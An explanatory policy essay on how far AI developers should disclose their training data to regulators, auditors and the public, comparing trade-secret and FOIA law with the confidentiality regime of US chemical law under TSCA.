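# How much training-data disclosure oversight needs and how trade secrets can be protected

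## Training data, trade secrets and the case for disclosure

Training data is the material that a developer uses to build an AI model. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, it includes web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives, users' conversations, ratings from paid reviewers and text that other models generated. Many developers treat this material, and above all how they chose it, as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it. But the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require them to publish a description of it. Regulators of chemicals, drugs and food have faced the same conflict between disclosure and secrecy for decades and have settled it in different ways.

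### The stages of training and the choices behind them

Developers train a large model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a dataset of trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses smaller, more specialised datasets to turn the model into a usable product. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to steer it. In other forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces the attempts that pass a check. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, which blends general text with code, mathematics and instructions. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining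 Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), but the midtraining dataset is typically smaller than the one for pretraining and larger than the one for fine-tuning.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows this in practice. Beam is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique and the rest were repeats. Beam's data mixture, meaning the proportions in which the company combined its sources, was as follows.

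| Category | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 35.5% |
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 35.0% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 23.9% |
| Web in other languages | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.0% |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

Machine-generated data came later, when Beam produced more than 100 million rollouts (recorded attempts at a task) during reinforcement learning.

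Reflection AI started from 245 billion raw web pages, some from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and the rest from outside providers that it does not name. Deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. Excluding non-English text, which was processed separately, these held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut that to 53 trillion, hand-built rules cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers (small models that score documents for quality) cut it to 9.7 trillion. Together, these three steps removed more than nine-tenths of the text. A widely used standard set of rules would have discarded 80 to 88 per cent of the technical web text that the company decided to keep. Two developers can therefore start from the same archive and end with very different data. This is why naming Common Crawl as a source leaves open what the developer selected and how it changed it, as Islam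 and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?*.

### Who wants to know

Bias auditors want to know whose language and experience a model learned from. Filters meant to raise quality can remove material by or about particular groups. Islam and Zaman cite an audit of C4, a well-known web corpus, which found that its filtering disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities. Beam's mixture table shows that web text in all languages other than English has a 5 per cent share, but not how that share splits between, say, Spanish and Swahili. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, matched each aim of transparency to the least disclosure that would serve it. They concluded that an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether data is representative. They also cautioned that representative data is neither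 necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can give extra weight to minority examples in a skewed dataset.

Safety auditors instead want to know what dangerous knowledge the model could have absorbed and whether its test results measure its ability. Reflection AI reports that it filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data, but to confirm this, an outsider would have to see what the filter removed and what it missed. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.

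Regulators want to check what companies tell them, and someone has to inspect the records to do that because questioning the model is not enough. As Shen and colleagues note, a model can retain a passage without ever reproducing it. No prompt will reveal whether people consented to the collection of their data or what the annotators earned.

People whose data was used for training usually want to know only whether it includes their name, photograph or medical history. Customers want to choose between products, but the answers they now get vary widely in quality. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) collects replies from companies selling AI to public bodies. A seller of software that detects objects in city streets received the lowest score on a three-point scale for writing that staff had "curated our proprietary training datasets" by methods "exceeding industry best-practice standards". A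 seller of a writing assistant received the highest score for stating that it trained on a random, de-identified sample of text from users with free accounts.

Copyright owners want to find their works in training data so that they can ask for payment or sue. The European Parliament has called for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training" (quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, 2026). Such a list would help a novelist, but it would not help a bias auditor much, because titles alone do not show how much weight each source had. The auditor needs the mixture, meaning the share of training data that came from each source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot audit the mixture from total token counts.

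### What a trade secret is

In the United States Code, *§1839. Definitions* (2021) gives the US definition of a trade secret, as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The definition covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, including compilations, methods, programs and codes, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have actual or potential independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the test was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily find it out. Under the present wording, information that every AI engineer knows does not qualify, even if the public does not know it.

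The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that it is not, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly ...", generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The phrase about configuration and assembly matters for training data because much of that data consists of public parts.

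A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for an exclusive right to it for a limited term, whereas the holder of a trade secret publishes nothing and is protected only against improper conduct such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Trade secret law allows a rival to discover the same method independently and, as a rule, to work it out by taking apart a lawfully acquired product. Copyright protects an author's work even after publication, so a novel in a training set is typically under someone else's copyright and is not a trade secret. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, and privacy law protects that person, including against the developer. A company may therefore have excellent reasons to withhold its users' conversations, but the main one is privacy rather than trade secrecy.

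### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

Confidential business information (CBI), a wider class than trade secrets, is information that a company gives a regulator and asks it not to release. Its limits matter in the United States because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that they obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, some federal appeals courts define "trade secret" more narrowly here than the definition above, as a secret plan, formula, process or device with a direct relationship to production. Most business information has to qualify as "confidential" to be withheld under the exemption.

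Until 2019, under a 1974 ruling, an agency that wanted to withhold information that companies were required to submit usually had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that it had no basis in the statute. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper publisher, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food-stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the sums. After a trial, a district court found the predicted harm speculative and ordered release. A grocers' trade group took the case to the Supreme Court and won. The majority held that "confidential" means private or secret, and that information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it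 as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* summarises Justice Breyer's partial dissent. Breyer warned that the public would lose access "whenever government and business wish it so", and wanted a third condition, that release would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests.

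The ruling made secrecy easier to claim but left agencies a good deal of control. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* gives officials three questions: whether the company keeps the information private, whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality, and, if it gave none, whether it had indicated that it would publish the information. If it had, the claim normally fails. An agency can thus decide how much of the information will count as confidential by what it tells companies when collecting it. Harm also matters again, because a separate provision of FOIA requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record. Courts disagree about what counts as harm here. One federal appeals court looks for commercial or financial harm to the company, while a trial court in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough.

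### Four items of training data

A list of the websites that a developer crawled can be a trade secret even though every address on it is public, because both definitions can cover a collection of public items. A long list that took months of testing might qualify, but the entry "Common Crawl" would not, because everyone in the field knows the archive. Much also depends on why the developer wants to keep the list secret. If the aim is to stop rivals from copying it, the secrecy has ordinary competitive value. Copyright owners could also use the list to sue, and it is arguable whether avoiding lawsuits counts as commercial value, because the explanatory recitals of the European Union's directive mention harm to "business or financial interests" as well as to the ability to compete.

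Mixture proportions have a better claim to trade-secret status. FOIA rulings in the Department of Justice's guide offer a parallel. One court protected the quantities of menthol in each brand of cigarette, while another refused trade-secret status to the names of inert pesticide ingredients because the names did not reveal the formula. Reflection AI can no longer claim Beam's five shares as a secret because it has published them, but finer proportions can be commercially valuable. The company sorted its English web text into twenty tiers of quality, kept the top nine and repeated the best of them about twice. Sampling evenly from the same tiers would have needed roughly 10 per cent more computing to do as well. Proportions are also easy to memorise, and the model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* allows for facts that an employee has memorised. Yet Islam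 and Zaman found that Meta's report on its first Llama model named the sources and gave the share of each, while its later reports did not. The same kind of fact can therefore be public for one model and secret for the next, depending on how the owner treats it.

A filtering program is the clearest trade secret of the four. US trade secret law lists programs and codes by name, and the program's value can be measured. Reflection AI would have needed about 35 per cent more computing to reach the same result on general web text if it had used a common open classifier instead of its own. But a developer can disclose a filter's effects without disclosing its code, as Reflection AI did when it published the amount of text that each step removed. A bias auditor will often care more about which dialects a filter discards than about how it is written.

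A licensing contract shows how CBI and trade secrets differ. Its price and terms would be valuable to the next publisher negotiating a deal, the parties usually agree to keep them confidential, and the directive's recitals mention information on customers and suppliers as something businesses keep secret. Under the general definitions, the terms could well be a trade secret. Under the narrow FOIA reading they probably are not, because a price is not part of a production process, but an agency could still withhold them as confidential commercial information. The existence of the deal is no longer secret once either side has announced it.

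### Publishing and showing in confidence

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* reports that industry groups warn too much detail would hand competitors "the keys to the kingdom", while their opponents answer that trade secrecy could become a "blanket excuse". The industry groups' warning is about publication, and it applies much less to an inspector who reads the same file and must keep it confidential, though inspectors can leak and their computers can be hacked.

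A trade secret keeps its legal protection when it is disclosed in confidence, but publication irreversibly ends the secrecy and exposes the information to everyone, including rivals and attackers. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* quotes an earlier Supreme Court decision recognizing that a person can speak in confidence while knowing that "limited others" will hear of it. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to pass on trade secrets without legal authority. In Europe, the EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place other laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities, and authorities that receive them remain bound by their duties of confidentiality. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to limit who sees the data after an overseer does, but it is not enough on its own to justify withholding the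 data from the overseer.

A drawback of confidential inspection is that everyone else must trust the overseer. If Reflection AI gave a regulator the names of its crawl providers in confidence, the names could remain a trade secret and the regulator could check where the pages came from. But a novelist or a patient who wanted to know whether those pages included their own would still not know.

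## Levels of disclosure, from a general description to the data itself

A novelist who asks whether a developer used her book needs only a yes or a no. An auditor who asks whether the data covers Swahili speakers fairly has to read a good deal of it. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into five levels according to what the developer hands over:

- Level 1a, dataset information: a description of what the data contains and how the developer processed it.
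- Level 1b, supply-chain information: a description of where the data came from, on what terms and through whose work.
- Level 2a, membership access: a yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the data (a membership query).
- Level 2b, subset access: part of the data, such as a sample, or the prompts that produced machine-generated text.
- Level 2c, full access: the whole dataset for one or more stages of training.

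### What "more detail" can mean

A demand for more detail can concern the unit that the developer describes (a source, a web domain or a single document), how complete the list of units is, whether it includes quantities, or who receives it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the EU's official form for training-data summaries, treats these very differently. A large developer names individual domains, which are a fairly fine unit, but only the top 10 per cent by amount of content scraped. It reports the quantity of its text by ticking one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and it need not give the exact mix of sources. Everyone can read the summary, but copyright owners could learn more than the public, because the Commission also recommends that developers tell them, on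 request, whether they scraped a domain that the list omits.

A disclosure also needs to define what its quantities count. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models that the team released along with much of their training data. It lists 753 billion tokens of French and 72 billion of Spanish, a split by language that Beam's mixture table lacks. But these figures count the text the team had ready for mixing, not the text the models trained on.

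Developers can also name their data without releasing it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorts models on a four-step scale, with separate steps for developers who list their sources in detail but keep the data proprietary and those whose named datasets are public. The K2 Team names its multilingual sources without redistributing the text, so even this unusually open release does not reach level 2c for all of its data. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) would determine the recipient early by asking whom companies publish for and what decisions the reports could inform.

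### One corpus at five levels

Take an invented developer, Alder, that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. Its web crawl covers 30 million domains.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | Share | Documents (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 6.0 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Machine-generated text | 2.0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Code | 1.5 | 15% | 1.5 |
| User chats | 0.4 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Licensed news | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
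| Total | 10.0 | 100% | 9.0 |

At level 1a, Alder could publish this:

> We train on trillions of tokens from the public web, code, licensed content, user interactions and synthetic data. The data may include personal information and copyrighted works. We remove duplicates and low-quality text.

It could also publish this:

> We train on 10 trillion tokens: 60% web text, 20% machine-generated text, 15% code, 4% user chats and 1% licensed news. English makes up 88% of the web text and Swahili 0.02%. Our quality filter discarded 85% of the English pages we crawled and 97% of the Swahili pages.

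Both texts belong to level 1a, because the taxonomy classifies disclosures by form, not granularity. Customers can learn from either text that Alder trains on user chats. From the precise one, a bias auditor can also learn that the model was trained on only about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili web text, partly because of the filter. Questioning the model would not confirm either text.

At level 1b, a reader would see something like this:

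> Our own crawler collected web pages from January 2024 to March 2026. We license news from 14 publishers under agreements that permit training. User chats come from free accounts whose owners did not opt out. Contractors in two countries employ the 2,300 people who rate our model's answers and pay them at least $6 an hour.

This disclosure answers questions about consent, licences and labour. The stated wage can be checked against payroll records, but not by inspecting the dataset. Shen and colleagues note that workers, users or data suppliers who know such statements are false may have to push for them to be checked.

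At level 2a, the novelist submits the text of her book and Alder's system returns only the word "Yes". She learns that the book is in the data, but not how Alder got it or how many times Alder repeated it in training. If the system had returned "No", she could not have confirmed the answer without the data itself.

Membership queries can also expose other people. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) notes that confirming a record's presence can reveal private information if the record contains it. The review argues that this risk is limited, because several people may fit the description an attacker submits unless the dataset covers a whole population, in which case membership reveals nothing new. That argument is weaker when the query contains a named person's exact words. Alder could reduce the risk by letting account holders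 search only their own chats.

At level 2b, an auditor might receive 10,000 documents drawn at random, each with a label:

> Document 4,182 of 10,000. Source: web crawl. Language: English. Times used in training: 2. Text: "To bleed a radiator, first turn off the heating and let the water cool..."

The auditor can now judge what passed the filter instead of relying on Alder's description, though a sample of this size would contain only about one Swahili page. Testers still need to check whether Alder really trained on these documents and whether it held anything back. They can probe the first by comparing the probability the model assigns to these documents with the probability it assigns to text from outside the training data. The second is much harder to check because testers have to guess what to look for.

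Level 2c gives the auditor all nine billion documents, which also provide what levels 1a, 2a and 2b would have shown. They do not provide the information on contracts and wages from level 1b, because it is not in the training data, so a higher level does not always include everything disclosed at the lower ones.

Full access to training data can expose errors that a description would not reveal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public post-training data of the language model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had used a standard method to filter out test questions and had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. The search found at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in one of the training datasets, an error the team has since fixed. A level 1a description would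 have truthfully mentioned the filter without revealing that test questions remained in the data.

### What counts as being in the data

A membership query needs a rule for deciding when two texts are the same. The usual rule counts a text as present if the data contains at least one of its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If n is small, almost every text counts as present because short phrases are so common, but if n is large, changing a few words is enough to hide a copy. The K2 Team searched its data for test questions using runs of eight tokens and a score for the whole overlap, and removed 88,625 documents from the datasets it had finished cleaning. The team acknowledges that this search will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

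Such misses are common. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They compared numerical representations of meaning and then had a language model judge the closest pairs. In two programming tests, they found at least one such item for 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. None of the published filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the pairs. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can also escape overlap checks and inflate scores.

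No single rule for what counts as a match will suit everyone who asks whether something is in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, which makes sense for judging a test score. That rule would be far too broad for copyright, which protects the way an author writes something, not the method for solving a puzzle. The novelist would want a "Yes" for a Spanish translation of her book, which an n-gram search of the English text would miss.

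A model's output also does not prove that a text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still finish up to 40 per cent of the passages. When they deleted every stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

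Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of all of them in the training data. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can therefore produce a passage that never appeared whole in its training data, and under an exact-match rule a developer can truthfully answer "No" about it. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this to get around such a rule.

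Alder could instead return the closest passages it holds, each with a similarity score, and let the novelist judge. That would be more useful than a yes or no, but it would also reveal more of the data, including other people's text.

### Which goals need which level

Here are most of the matches that Shen and colleagues make between aims and minimum disclosures:

| Goal | Minimum level | How far outsiders can check |
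|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data contains personal information | 1a and 1b | Regulators may need the dataset, or complaints about what the model reveals |
| Learn whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | 2a | Users can test what the model reveals, but cannot rule out use |
| Confirm that the developer collected diverse data | 1a and 1b | Regulators can check with more access |
| Confirm steps to improve data quality | 1a and 1b | Regulators can inspect the processing code |
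| Judge whether the data is representative | 2b or 2c | No separate check listed |
| Protect copyright | 2a | Checking the answers takes the training data |
| Confirm that the developer follows licensing law | 1b | Regulators may depend on complaints from data owners |
| Rule out overlap between training data and tests | 1a | The model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
| Find particular test questions in the data | 2a | Checking the answers takes the training data |
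| Choose products whose makers pay data workers fairly | 1b | Consumers cannot check |

The table shows why a single public document cannot serve everyone. However, the level of disclosure it lists for ruling out overlap looks insufficient, because the Olmo 3 case suggests that a description of the filter gives little assurance and that someone independent has to search the data.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

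Shen and colleagues say a law has a "specification gap" when the disclosure it requires could not achieve the law's aim even if every developer complied. When they wrote in January 2026, no policy required the membership access that people need to find out whether a developer used their personal data. Likewise, Alder's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works would not help the novelist find out whether Alder used her work.

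The enforcement gap concerns both whether developers publish what the law requires and whether what they publish is true. A developer that names its sources may invite copyright and privacy suits that cost more than the penalty for saying too little. Few agencies have the expertise to check disclosures for accuracy, and even American food labels, which are much simpler, go largely unchecked. Shen and colleagues want legislators to name one responsible agency, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation.

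Accurate disclosure may still change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Readers may not be able to absorb the information, as with the 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans in the United States. They may also have no alternative, for example if every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted news. Under the EU form, Alder would list 3 million domains. Few novelists would read the list, but a journalist could search it and report which publishers appear. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* suggests tools that would help them, including statistical measurements of datasets too large to read and interactive displays that let different groups explore their own questions.

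### Why the developer chose the data

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects that a list of a dataset's contents leaves out why the developer chose them. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that teams build datasets through improvisation and repeated revision, then document them as if they had followed an orderly plan. Readers therefore cannot tell where the team might have chosen differently.

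The objection applies even to Alder's most precise text. An auditor who reads that the filter discarded 97 per cent of Swahili pages still does not know whether Alder tested the filter on Swahili, or whether it knew of the problem and judged a better filter too expensive.

Records of decisions would partly answer the objection. The K2 Team compared three candidate mixtures, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in examples of instructions and answers. In small trial models, the instruction-heavy mixture scored best, averaging 40.5 across 13 tests against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. But the team projected that in a model about twenty times larger, the web-heavy mixture would score 57.4 and the instruction-heavy one 55.1, and it chose the web-heavy mixture. A critic can dispute that choice because the team published the options it rejected and the measure it used. The comparison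 does not explain other choices, such as the share given to languages other than English, which was 5 per cent in all three mixtures.

Formats for recording reasons already exist. *AI Training DataBrief*, a briefing for Virginia's legislature, describes datasheets, which cover the motivation for a dataset and how its creators collected it, and data statements, which include a "curation rationale". A developer that fills in either form after training could still produce the tidy story that Orr criticises. Dated experiment logs and notes of rejected options would be harder to tidy up, but they would also help rivals avoid repeating failed experiments. Developers therefore have a stronger case for showing such records only to an inspector than for withholding a list of domains from the public.

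## Chemical law, where secrecy claims must be justified and expire

US chemical law already sorts a company's information by who may see it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the industrial chemicals they make, and section 14 determines what the agency must keep secret. Congress substantially revised the text in 2016, and the current version is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

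The earlier version of the law made secrecy easy to get and keep. It did not require companies to justify most claims or EPA to review claims on a schedule, and it set no end date. EWG, an environmental campaign group, found in 2009 that companies had claimed confidentiality for nearly two-thirds of the 17,000 chemicals added to the national list since 1979. That count does not measure how often companies had a good reason for secrecy.

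### Three classes of information

Section 14 now treats information in three ways.

| Class | What it covers | Must the company give reasons? | Does protection expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confidential | Health and safety studies; production totals, as sums or ranges; general descriptions of processes and uses | No claim is possible | There is no protection |
| Confidential without reasons | Details of the manufacturing process; customers and suppliers; sales information; proportions of a mixture; specific uses; a company's production volumes; the identity of a chemical not yet on sale | Not routinely, but EPA can demand them later | No fixed limit |
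| Confidential only with reasons | The identity of a chemical on sale; anything else outside the first two classes, such as the maker's name | Yes | After ten years, unless EPA renews it |

Some information in health and safety studies can be kept secret. EPA may not release anything in a study that reveals how a company makes a chemical or what proportions it uses in a mixture. EPA's confidentiality rule (EPA, 2023) also treats some contents of a study document as separate from the study, including the company's name, the names of laboratory staff, internal product codes, marketing plans and costs. The company can claim secrecy for the laboratory's name only if the laboratory belongs to the company or has close ties to it.

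The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, challenged these exclusions in court, arguing that a "study" means the whole document. It warned that the public would find it harder to judge how people use a chemical and how reliable the studies are. Judge Edwards (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected EDF's reading and held that the term covers the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it. The court accepted that the missing details might be relevant to a chemical's effects in general, but held that product information is not part of an evaluation of, say, how many water fleas die. EDF's point about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a reader may well want to know that a company tested its own product.

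The court also held that the act permits but does not require EPA to publish most non-confidential information. A study that no company can keep secret may therefore remain unpublished in EPA's files until someone asks for it. EPA cannot refuse a FOIA request for such a study on grounds of business confidentiality.

Companies do not have to justify keeping mixture proportions secret. These proportions are the chemical counterpart of an AI developer's data mixture. The public gets less precise information instead. For example, if the exact total production of a chemical would reveal one company's output, EPA can publish a range.

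### One chemical from filing to expiry

Suppose that a company called Corvane invents a paint additive. At least 90 days before making it, Corvane must send EPA a premanufacture notice. Such notices often run to hundreds of pages and describe the molecule, its production, its uses, its possible release into the environment and any test results. Corvane must claim confidentiality in the same filing. An official of the company has to certify that:

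- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential;
- no other federal law requires disclosure;
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- it has a reasonable basis to believe that nobody can readily discover the information by reverse engineering, meaning by analysing the product.

The third statement keeps in chemical law much of the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court removed from FOIA in *Argus Leader*. Congress wrote a competitive-harm requirement into TSCA, so a company cannot rely only on having treated the information as private.

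Corvane also supplies a redacted copy of its documents and a generic name that EPA can use in public. The generic name must describe the molecule's structure as specifically as practicable while hiding the features that give Corvane its advantage. If the secret is a chain of eight carbon atoms attached to a benzoate, a common chemical group, the generic name might be "alkyl benzoate". A reader would learn the type of molecule but not the length of the chain. EPA can ask for a better name, but it considers a full review of every generic name impractical.

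At this stage, Corvane does not have to justify keeping the molecule's identity secret, because the additive is not yet on sale. If EPA allows production, it adds the molecule to the TSCA Inventory, the national list of chemicals in commerce, once manufacture begins. The public part shows a random six-digit accession number, and the confidential part holds the true identity.

Before the 2016 reform, EPA's rules required companies to justify an identity claim once the chemical reached the market. The 2023 rule dropped that requirement, and EDF challenged the change too. Edwards's court sided with EPA because Congress had exempted claims made before sale and set no end date for the exemption. Corvane therefore has to justify its claim only when it next reports on the additive or when something else, such as a FOIA request for the name, triggers a review. Manufacturers report every four years,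 but only on chemicals above certain production volumes. A low-volume chemical's identity could stay secret, and the claim unchecked, for years after people began using it.

When Corvane does report, it must answer written questions, including what harm disclosure would cause and whether the information is already public, such as in a patent. EPA has 90 days to decide. It must review every identity claim for a chemical on sale, plus at least a quarter of the other claims that must be justified. Corvane gets ten business days to correct an incomplete claim. If EPA rejects the claim, it must explain why and wait at least 30 days before releasing the information, which gives Corvane time to sue.

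If EPA accepts the claim, it keeps the identity secret for ten years. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) explains that this period runs from the first approved claim for the substance, and later claims do not restart it. If another company had had a claim approved for the same molecule three years earlier, Corvane's protection would end three years sooner.

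EPA must warn Corvane at least 60 days before the protection expires, and Corvane must request an extension at least 30 days before. EPA can extend protection for up to ten years at a time, as often as the company can justify it. The time limit therefore forces the company to justify the secrecy again, though the name may never become public.

According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), if Corvane does not request an extension by the deadline, its claim lapses and EPA may publish the information without further notice. If EPA is late in sending its warning or finishing its review, the information stays secret until EPA has done so.

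Under the 2023 rule, Corvane could also have lost its secret if another company failed to act. An importer of the additive might know only its accession number, but the rule still expected the importer to claim and justify confidentiality for the molecule when reporting. If the importer did not, EPA could move the molecule's identity to the public Inventory. Edwards's court struck down this part of the rule because the importer could not justify confidentiality for an identity it did not know, and because reporting the accession number did not reveal that identity.

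### Who may see a secret anyway

Confidentiality under TSCA mainly keeps information from the public and from competitors. Federal officials can see it if they need it for work on health, the environment or law enforcement. Contractors can see it if they need it for government work under the act. State, local and tribal governments can request it to administer or enforce a law if they have an agreement with EPA and can protect the information about as well as EPA does.

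A doctor or nurse treating a patient can obtain the identity of a chemical even without an emergency. So can health and environmental professionals who work for a federal or state agency or a tribal government. They must first explain in writing why they need the information and sign a confidentiality agreement. They must also have reason to suspect that someone was exposed to the chemical or that it escaped into the environment, and that the information will help them respond. They may not use the information for any other purpose without permission.

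More people can request the information in an emergency. Poison-control staff, firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews qualify, as well as doctors, nurses and public health officials. They need a reasonable basis to suspect that an emergency exists, that the information will help with treatment or that someone has probably been exposed. They have to sign a confidentiality agreement only if the company asks for one, and EPA can give them the information before they sign. EPA (2018) issued separate guidance for emergency and non-emergency requests.

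EPA must also disclose a secret more widely if it determines that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. If EPA bans or phases out a chemical, the law presumes that the secret loses its protection, though the company can ask EPA to withhold the information or delay its release.

University researchers, journalists and people who live near a factory have no such access in their own right. A university toxicologist could see the chemical's name while working as a government contractor, but not because she wanted to study the chemical.

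### What EPA found when it reviewed claims

A "case" in EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* can contain several claims. The table shows the outcomes of cases that EPA received from 22 June 2016 onwards.

| Received up to | All claims approved | All claims denied | Some approved, some denied | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 1,581 |
| 1 October 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 | 10,229 |
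| 1 April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 10,693 |

By April 2025, EPA had rejected at least one secrecy claim in about 39 per cent of the cases it had decided. Some of these rejections may have been due to poor paperwork rather than a secret that did not deserve protection, but either way the company had failed to justify its claim. EPA accepted every claim it reviewed in about 61 per cent of cases, so it would be wrong to assume that most chemical secrecy is a pretext.

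The share of cases in which EPA denied everything fell from 38 per cent in the 2020 figures to 28 per cent in 2025. But the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because in August 2021 EPA began to count many filings that covered several chemicals as several cases. In the six months between the last two rows, full approvals rose by 150, full denials by 196 and mixed decisions by 118. EPA sometimes corrects old figures, but these figures suggest that about two-thirds of its new decisions were denials in full or in part.

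Many claims never reached a decision. EPA found every claim exempt from review in 4,006 cases, and companies withdrew all their claims in another 573. Subtracting the finished cases from the total leaves about 7,500 under review in April 2025, but the statistics list 17,364. The lower figure is close to the 7,121 cases that EPA reported as pending six months earlier. Fewer than 2,000 new cases arrived in those six months, so most of the backlog had probably waited longer than 90 days, although some older chemicals fell under a separate review with a later deadline.

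Reviewing claims takes staff and working computer systems, and technical faults delayed some of EPA's decisions in 2024. The cost the 2023 rule added for companies looks small by comparison. EPA estimated that the rule would cost all companies together about $273,000 in the first year and $46,000 in each later year, on top of what they already spend preparing and defending claims under the act.

### The first claims to expire

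The first ten-year claims began to expire on 22 June 2026. EPA expected this to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe, a law firm. EPA's first list covered claims due to expire by 31 July, and the agency planned to update it monthly. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List Of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* (2026) notes that the list gives case numbers, dates and types of filing but not company names. Companies therefore have to check the case numbers against their own records, and outsiders cannot tell from the list whose claims are about to expire.

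To keep a claim that expired on 22 June, a company had to apply by 23 May through a new online tool. It could write new reasons or, for information other than a chemical's identity, ask EPA to reconsider the original ones. It could not add new claims or renew ones that EPA had rejected. EPA must review every renewal request, but it reviews many first-time claims only by sampling, so some companies will have to justify claims that EPA has never examined. Beveridge & Diamond, another law firm, advises clients to update their old reasons rather than resubmit them unchanged.

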